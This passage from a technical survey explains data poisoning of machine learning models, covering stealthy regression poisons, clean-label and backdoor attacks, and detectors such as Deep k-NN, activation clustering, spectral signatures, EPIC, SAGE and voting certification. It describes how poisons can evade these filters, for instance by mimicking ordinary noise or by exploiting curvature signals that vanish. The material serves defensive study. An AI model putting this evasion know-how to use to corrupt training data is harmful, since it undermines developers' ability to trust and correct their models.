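With $\alpha = 1$, the attacker cares only about damage, and with smaller values she gives more weight to the detection risk $R$. To calculate $R$, the researchers draw two lines parallel to the clean regression line, one standard deviation of the clean errors above and below it. They multiply the poisons' loss relative to one line by their loss relative to the other. For a single poison at a vertical distance $r$ from the clean line, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, this gives

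$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r^2 - \sigma^2\right)^2$$

If $\sigma = 1$, the risk is 0.25 for a poison on the clean line, 0 at a distance of 1, and 16 at a distance of 3. The attacker therefore lowers the risk by placing poisons about as far from the line as ordinary noisy points, and raises the validation loss by placing them where they tilt the line most. The method also rescales the two parts of the objective, because otherwise one dominates and the poisons switch abruptly from extreme outliers to ordinary points as $\alpha$ changes.

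The experiments used models that predicted loan interest rates, house prices, energy use and a heart-disease measure, with poison fractions up to 45%. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. The researchers tried defending with Sever, with Huber regression, which reduces the influence of large errors, and with TRIM, which repeatedly fits a model and keeps the points with the smallest errors.

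Making the attacks stealthy reduced the damage to an undefended model, but they still caused substantial errors. With $\alpha = 0.1$, most defences made predictions worse than having no defence. Some also did harm against the unrestrained attack once the poison fraction exceeded about 15%. The results were similar for small neural networks. The settings may explain part of the harm, since the researchers set the defences that need a rejection rate to discard 40% of the points, even when far fewer were poisoned.

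TRIM can fail even when the developer knows the exact number of poisons. In the one-weight regression, ten clean points give a weight of 1, and the attacker adds poisons at $x = 3$ with label −1. Three poisons (23% of the training set) lower the weight to 0.03, and the prediction is off by 0.97 for each clean point and 1.08 for each poison. Four poisons (29%) lower the weight to −0.04, and the errors become 1.04 for each clean point and 0.87 for each poison. A filter that discards the points with the largest errors would then discard clean points first. In the paper's synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poisons at about 24%.

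The paper's proposed defence, BayesClean, uses Bayesian linear regression to estimate a standard deviation for each prediction, which includes both the noise in the data and the uncertainty about the weights. Points that disagree with the rest increase the estimated noise, so the band of acceptable values widens as the attacker adds poisons. BayesClean doesn't need trusted data or an estimate of the poison fraction. It was competitive with the other defences against small, aggressive attacks, and did better than most of them when the poison fraction exceeded 20–30%, including against stealthy attacks.

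In the experiments, BayesClean kept only points within half a standard deviation of the prediction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, only about 38% of them fall within that range, so the defence may discard many good points. The researchers also didn't optimise an attack against BayesClean itself, and the filters that Koh and colleagues defeated had looked effective until someone optimised attacks against them.

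### Whether lower accuracy reveals the attack

A developer can notice an indiscriminate attack by the drop in accuracy if they have a baseline to compare with. For example, a company that retrains its spam filter every month will know something is wrong if the error jumps from 3% to 24%, although the cause could also be a change in the kind of email people send.

Someone training a model for a new task may have no such reference. In tests by Suya and colleagues, an SVM's error on clean data was 0.3% for telling the digits 6 and 9 apart but 21.5% for predicting income from census records. An error of 23.7% on the poisoned spam data could therefore look like the effect of a difficult task.

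Testing on a held-out part of the same collection can understate a model's error, because that part contains poisons too. With three poisons per 100 clean emails, the effect is small, since a true error of 23.7% appears as 23.0% even if the model fits all the poisons. But when every image carries a perturbation, as in the kernel attack by Yuan and Wu, a model that has learned the added patterns would probably do well on held-out images and fail only on clean ones.

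*A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) points out that choosing good settings for many anomaly detectors requires a clean validation set, which isn't available if poisons are already mixed into the data. A small trusted set would help, for example by letting the developer reject any point that noticeably changes a model trained on that set. Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers can stop attackers with a small set without also rejecting unusual clean examples. A developer with a large trusted set could train on it alone.

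The arrival dates of examples can also provide a reference. Koh and colleagues describe a 2008 defence that relies on attacks occurring in short periods within a long span of data collection. An attacker who adds poisons steadily from the beginning would violate that assumption, and the developer would never have seen a clean model's accuracy.

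## Detecting correctly labelled poisons in learned features

A targeted attack barely affects a model's accuracy, so a developer has to look for it in the training data. Clean-label poisons are hard to find because their labels are correct and their pixels have hardly changed. But their features may have changed a great deal, and most detectors for these poisons look for images whose features don't match their class.

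### What human inspectors miss

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can find poisons by looking at the images. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack, and hired 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. Each annotator saw the images and labels of one set and marked those that seemed altered or wrongly labelled.

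Five of the attacks perturb images but keep their labels. The annotators missed over 86% of these poisons on average. They also flagged 9% of the clean images across the study, and flagging images at random at that rate would miss about 91% of the poisons. The annotators did far better when labels were wrong, missing 8% of the poisons from an attack that only flips labels and 11% of those from ten attacks that change both image and label. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so the results may differ for larger photographs.

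Simple outlier scores could not replace people in selecting clean images. In one test, Zeng and colleagues used each of five such scores to pick the 100 cleanest-looking images from a class in which 10% of the images were feature-collision poisons. A random selection would contain 90 clean images on average. Using the best score yielded about 92 clean images, and using the worst yielded about 73.

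### Comparing a poison with its neighbours

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, use the labels of nearby images instead. For each training image, the defender finds the $k$ images with the most similar features, and removes the training image if its label isn't the most common one among them. This defense is suited to collision and polytope attacks, which place poisons near the target and therefore often among images of the target's class.

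The choice of $k$ matters because a poison's nearest neighbours may be other poisons with the same label. Suppose five poisons labelled "ship" sit close together among frogs. With $k = 3$, all three of a poison's nearest neighbours may be poisons, so it stays in the training set. With $k = 11$, at most four neighbours are poisons and the other seven are frogs, so the defender removes it. Poisons can't form a majority if $k$ is more than twice their number. The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, but Peri and colleagues got good results with any $k$ between one and two times the number of images per class.

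With $k = 5{,}000$, the method found 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and discarded 0.6% of the clean images. With $k = 50$, it found all 510 Convex Polytope poisons in a much smaller training set and discarded 4.3% of the clean images. The attacks no longer worked after this filtering. Peri and colleagues also found that the method is weaker when the target's class is rare, because that class may have too few images to outvote the poisons. Copying the images of rare classes until all classes were the same size largely solved this.

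These tests favoured the defender in one respect, because she computed the features with a network trained only on clean data, so training on the poisons had not yet changed those features. The method also relies on the poisons' features lying among those of another class, and Peri and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail against attacks that place them elsewhere.

### Searching each class for a hidden group

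Two older detectors look for a separate group of images within each class, without comparing an image to its neighbours in other classes. Researchers developed both to detect backdoor attacks that use mislabelled images. If a network learns to classify stop signs with a sticker as speed limit signs, it bases that label on different evidence than it uses for real speed limit signs, so its features for the two groups may differ.

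Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proceed as follows:

1. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data and records the activations of its last hidden layer for every training example.
2. She separates the examples by label and compresses each class's activations to about ten numbers per example.
3. She divides each class into two clusters with 2-means, an algorithm that puts every point with the nearer of two centres.
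4. She decides whether either cluster contains poisons, for example by training a new network without it and checking which class that network assigns to the missing examples.

The fourth step is necessary because 2-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. When 10% of each class in a handwritten-digit dataset was mislabelled digits with a trigger, clustering separated poisons from clean images with 99.97% accuracy.

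Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction instead of two clusters. For each class, the defender subtracts the mean feature vector, finds the direction in which the remaining vectors vary most, and removes the examples that lie farthest along it. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the class consists of poisons, and their mean lies at a distance $\Delta$ from the clean mean. The poisons then add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between the two means. Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate the groups if

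$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. If poisons make up 10% of a class, a gap of about 7.7 standard deviations is enough. At 1%, the proof requires about 24.5. The method may work with smaller gaps, but the formula shows that poisons can hide by being few or by staying close to their own class.

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled, triggered images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In most tests, one round of removal left ten poisons or fewer, and the backdoor no longer worked after retraining. The spectral method did much worse in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), which uses feature collision to make correctly labelled poisons. Each poisoned class had 800 images, of which 100 were poisons. The method flagged 135 images per class, but for most pairs of classes none of them was a poison,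 even though the researchers had specified which class to search.

Activation clustering has a similar weakness. If clean-label poisons don't form a separate group, 2-means splits the class along some natural difference between its images, so discarding either cluster removes mostly clean data.

### Poisons that need only the right gradient

Gradient-matched poisons don't have to sit near the target, although they may when the victim trains only a linear head. For an image with feature vector $z$, predicted class probabilities $p$ and label $y$, the gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the head's weights is $(p - e_y)z^\top$. Here $e_y$ is a vector with a 1 for class $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The cosine between a poison's gradient and that of a target $t$ with the base-class label $b$ is therefore

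$$\cos(p_x - e_b,\; p_t - e_b)\,\cos(z_x,\; z_t)$$

This is close to 1 only if the poison's features point in almost the same direction as the target's, so the attack is close to feature collision. When every layer trains, the gradient also covers the earlier layers' weights. The attacker can then match the target's gradient partly through those layers, and the poison's features need not be as close to the target's.

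Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, found that gradient-matched poisons could lie in either class or near the boundary, depending on the stage of training. They also looked for the smallest subset of poisons that was enough for the attack to succeed. This subset was only 8% of 500 poisons for a network trained from scratch, but about 90% of the poisons for Bullseye Polytope with a frozen extractor. They think most base images can't reach the target's gradient within the perturbation budget because the gradient has so many dimensions when all layers train.

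The effective poisons become isolated from other examples early in training. Each starts from a different photograph and approaches the target's gradient by a different route, so its gradient resembles neither those of its own class nor those of the other poisons. Their defence, EPIC, removes such examples during training:

1. The developer trains on all the data for a few epochs.
2. For each example, she computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer, which is much cheaper than the gradient for all the weights.
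3. In each class, she picks a set of representative examples, called medoids, so that every example has a medoid with a similar gradient. An isolated example usually becomes a medoid itself, because no other medoid represents it well.
4. She assigns each example to its nearest medoid and removes any medoid that no other example has joined.
5. She resumes training and repeats the search every few epochs.

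Yang and colleagues compared EPIC with the other detectors on gradient-matched poisons for CIFAR-10. The version of EPIC in the table uses 10% of the data as medoids.

| Defence | Attack success, 40 epochs (%) | Accuracy, 40 epochs (%) | Attack success, 200 epochs (%) | Accuracy, 200 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 92.5 | 45 | 95.0 |
| Deep k-NN | 21 | 91.9 | – | – |
| Spectral signatures | 17 | 90.1 | 10 | 93.0 |
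| Activation clustering | 9 | 84.2 | 11 | 90.9 |
| EPIC | 2.7 | 90.9 | 2.3 | 92.5 |

Deep k-NN made little difference, as expected for poisons that needn't lie among the target's class. Activation clustering helped more but greatly reduced accuracy, presumably because it discarded many clean images.

An attacker could try to defeat EPIC by crafting groups of poisons with nearly identical gradients. Poisons in the same group would share a medoid, so none would be isolated. Yang and colleagues expect that keeping the gradients similar throughout training would take too much computation and might weaken the attack, but they did not test this. They also leave open whether a better choice of base images would produce such groups.

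### Starting from a few known poisons

Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, assumes that an investigator has already checked a few training images and found both clean ones and poisons. For CIFAR-10, the standard set of checked images has 22 images, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons from the base class.

So few examples can't train a detector, so SAGE compares images in a feature space that it learns from other data. Han and colleagues train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. In each training step, the network predicts the labels of some images by averaging the labels of others, with more weight on those with similar features. This teaches it to place images of the same class close together. They then freeze the network and use the same kind of average to estimate how likely a CIFAR-10 training image $i$ is to be a poison:

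$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and checked image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the checked image is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The parameter $\tau$, learned on CIFAR-100, sets how strongly the average favours the most similar images. SAGE removes image $i$ if $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5. For example, if $\tau = 13$ and an image has a similarity of 0.5 to all 20 clean examples, the two poisons outweigh the clean examples when each has a similarity of at least 0.68 to the image.

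Han and colleagues tested SAGE on sets of 500 poisons. The following results are averages over 20 trials, with pixel changes of up to 16 out of 255.

| Attack and defence | Poisons found | Images removed | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, no defence | – | – | 25 |
| Deep k-NN | 85 | 273 | 10 |
| EPIC | 454 | 9,190 | 0 |
| SAGE | 497 | 769 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope, no defence | – | – | 100 |
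| Deep k-NN | 176 | 363 | 0 |
| EPIC | 481 | 9,237 | 15 |
| SAGE | 496 | 832 | 0 |
| Gradient matching, no defence | – | – | 95 |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10 |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5 |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5 |

With pixel limits of 8, 16 and 22, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average, and no attack succeeded more than 5% of the time. Against gradient matching, SAGE always removed fewer than 900 images, while EPIC removed over 19,000. The most SAGE removed was 995, against feature collision with a limit of 8. The base class has 5,000 images, so SAGE isn't just rejecting the whole class.

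Deep k-NN found far fewer collision poisons here than in the tests by Peri and colleagues. Their poisons had no strict pixel limit and contained a faint copy of the target, so they probably came much closer to it. With a strict limit, many poisons may stay among their own class. Removing the minority that reached the target's class seems to have been enough to stop most of the attacks.

The success rates for gradient matching are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell from 94.9% without a defence to 90.1% with Deep k-NN, which had removed only 225 of the 50,000 images. Removing so few images should hardly affect accuracy, so the defended and undefended models probably differed in some other way, which may also have weakened the attack. The number of poisons found is better evidence here, and SAGE is clearly ahead on that measure. EPIC found 12% of the poisons while discarding 40% of the data,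 which is worse than random removal, though it may still have caught the few effective poisons.

SAGE did less well on TinyImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons and removed 187 images in all. The attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10% (from six successes to two in 20 trials). Deep k-NN reduced it to 20%, and EPIC left it unchanged. SAGE also reduced the success rates of four clean-label backdoor attacks from over 89% to between 13% and 46%.

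Finding the first two poisons could take a lot of work. At a poison fraction of 1%, a perfect inspector would have to check about 200 random images. If inspectors catch only 14% of the poisons and flag 9% of clean images, as the annotators did, they would have to check about 1,400. They would then have two real poisons among some 130 false alarms, and no way to tell them apart. The assumption is more plausible after an attack has been discovered and investigators have traced the error to particular training images. SAGE could then find the rest before the developer retrains.

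A detector that relies on images presumed clean can fail if one of them is a poison. Zeng and colleagues tested a backdoor detector that uses 100 trusted images, and one poison among them cut the share of poisons it found from 99.95% to 3%. SAGE needs only 20 trusted images, but Han and colleagues did not test what happens if one of them is a poison. They also did not test an attacker who makes the poisons dissimilar from one another, which would undermine the method's main assumption.

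### Which features to search

Training a network on poisoned data can remove the mismatch used to detect the poison. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured this effect with a backdoor attack that flips 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and alters no images. In one test, the trained network gave the attacker's label to 99.7% of test images that came from a chosen class and contained a trigger.

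Dey and Islam scored each training image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label. They kept this test fixed and changed only the network that supplied the features. To measure success they used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped image scores higher than a randomly chosen image with its original label. A random score gives 0.5. In an attack that makes the model call dogs cats, the results were:

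- 0.546 with the victim's own features
- 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network that learned without labels
- 0.995 with the victim's architecture trained on the correct labels

The third result rules out the explanation that networks trained with labels have unsuitable features. The victim's features fail because training has moved the wrongly labelled dogs among the cats, where their neighbours have the same label. An independent extractor was not trained on those labels, so it leaves the dogs among other dogs.

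In tests by Shafahi and colleagues, the single poisoned frog image also moved back among the other frogs in feature space once the victim trained every layer, so a neighbour test on the trained network would not flag it.

An independent extractor helps less with clean-label poisons, though. If the attacker made the perturbation for another network, an unrelated extractor may give a poison labelled "frog" the features of an ordinary frog, so the label looks correct. A neighbour test probably works best on a network that resembles the victim but wasn't trained on the poisons, as in the tests by Peri and colleagues. SAGE can use an unrelated extractor because it compares images with known poisons rather than looking for wrong labels.

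Detectors that search for groups can depend on the victim's features. In the dog-and-cat test, activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 on the victim's features but 0.122 on DINOv2's, where it generally rated the flipped images as less suspicious than the others. The poisoned network separates the flipped images from the others because it, unlike DINOv2, has learned the trigger.

Dey and Islam also found that the best detector can be the easiest to evade. A test that compares each image with the class averages was usually better than the neighbour test at preventing the backdoor. But when an attacker chose which labels to flip to evade that test, it detected only 1.4% of the flips, while the neighbour test detected 58.5% of them.

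*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters paired image and text data before any training, using fixed public feature extractors. One of its six measures compares an image's caption with the captions of the most similar images. Another detects phrases that recur across the dataset. The method combines the measures' rankings and does not need the poison fraction to set how much data to remove. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean pairs. It failed against some attackers who knew how it worked, and it also removed data from sets that contained no poisons.

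### A large effect with a vanishing signal

Some detectors look for traces of poisoning in the trained model instead of the data. One possible trace is curvature, a measure of how sharply the loss changes as an input changes. If a backdoor makes the model very sensitive to a trigger, the direction of greatest curvature may reveal it. Granziol (2026) proves in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* that this signal can almost disappear while the poison still works.

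The proof uses kernel ridge regression, a standard stand-in for very wide networks. Suppose $m$ nearly identical poisons with the wrong label $y$ lie at one point, and a test input with the trigger lies at a distance $r$ from them. With a Gaussian kernel of width $\ell$, the poisons change the prediction for that input by

$$\Delta f = e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}\,\frac{m\,y}{m + c}$$

where $c$ grows with the penalty on the model's weights. The curvature signal is the squared slope of the prediction:

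$$\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2 = \frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,(\Delta f)^2$$

The poisons raise the prediction in a smooth bump that is flat at its peak, where the curvature signal vanishes. At $r = \ell$, the prediction at the input rises by 61% of the maximum. At $r = 0.1\,\ell$, it rises by 99.5% of the maximum, but the curvature signal is about 37 times smaller than at $r = \ell$. A linear model has no flat peak, so the signal doesn't vanish.

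The formula covers only one part of the curvature, and the other part is small only when the prediction is close to the label used in the loss. The proof also assumes that the poisons form a tight cluster and dominate the prediction near the trigger. Granziol's experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 still support the general idea, because the backdoor began to work at lower poison fractions than were needed for its trigger to appear in the curvature.

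This result concerns mislabelled poisons with a trigger. Nobody has shown that it holds for clean-label poisons, which have correct labels and come from different photographs. The effective clean-label poisons that Yang and colleagues studied also had dissimilar gradients. The result doesn't imply that Deep k-NN or SAGE, which don't measure curvature, would fail to detect clean-label poisons.

### Limiting the harm by voting

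A developer can also limit what poisons do without finding any of them. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) describes one such method, Deep Partition Aggregation, and extends it to data whose examples are linked in a graph. The developer uses a fixed rule, called a hash function, to split the training data into separate parts, then trains one model on each part and has the models vote on every prediction. If each poison can affect only one part, it can change at most one vote.

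Suppose the winning label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$. A poison can at worst move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The prediction therefore can't change with $m$ poisons if

$$n_1 - n_2 > 2m$$

With 50 models and a vote of 35 to 9, no 12 poisons can change the prediction, whatever they look like and however much the attacker knows. If altering an image can also move it to another part of the training data, one poison may affect two votes, and the guarantee covers only 6.

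The method loses accuracy because each model trains on little data. The experiments on CIFAR-10 often used 500 poisons. Guaranteeing a prediction against that many requires the winning class to lead by more than 1,000 votes, so the developer needs at least 1,001 models. Each would train on about 50 of the 50,000 images, or five per class, and would probably be too inaccurate to produce such a lead. The guarantee is useful mainly against attacks with few poisons, such as the five that Convex Polytope used, and only for predictions on which the models largely agree.

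The basic guarantee is also pessimistic, since it assumes that a single poison can always change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many flipped labels each model can withstand. If every model in the example could withstand two flips, changing 13 votes would take 39 flips instead of 13. In the paper's results, when the models are robust, splitting the data into a few parts gives stronger guarantees than splitting it very finely, so each model can train on more data. The exact calculation applies to sufficiently wide networks and covers only flipped labels, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who alters images and leaves their labels correct.
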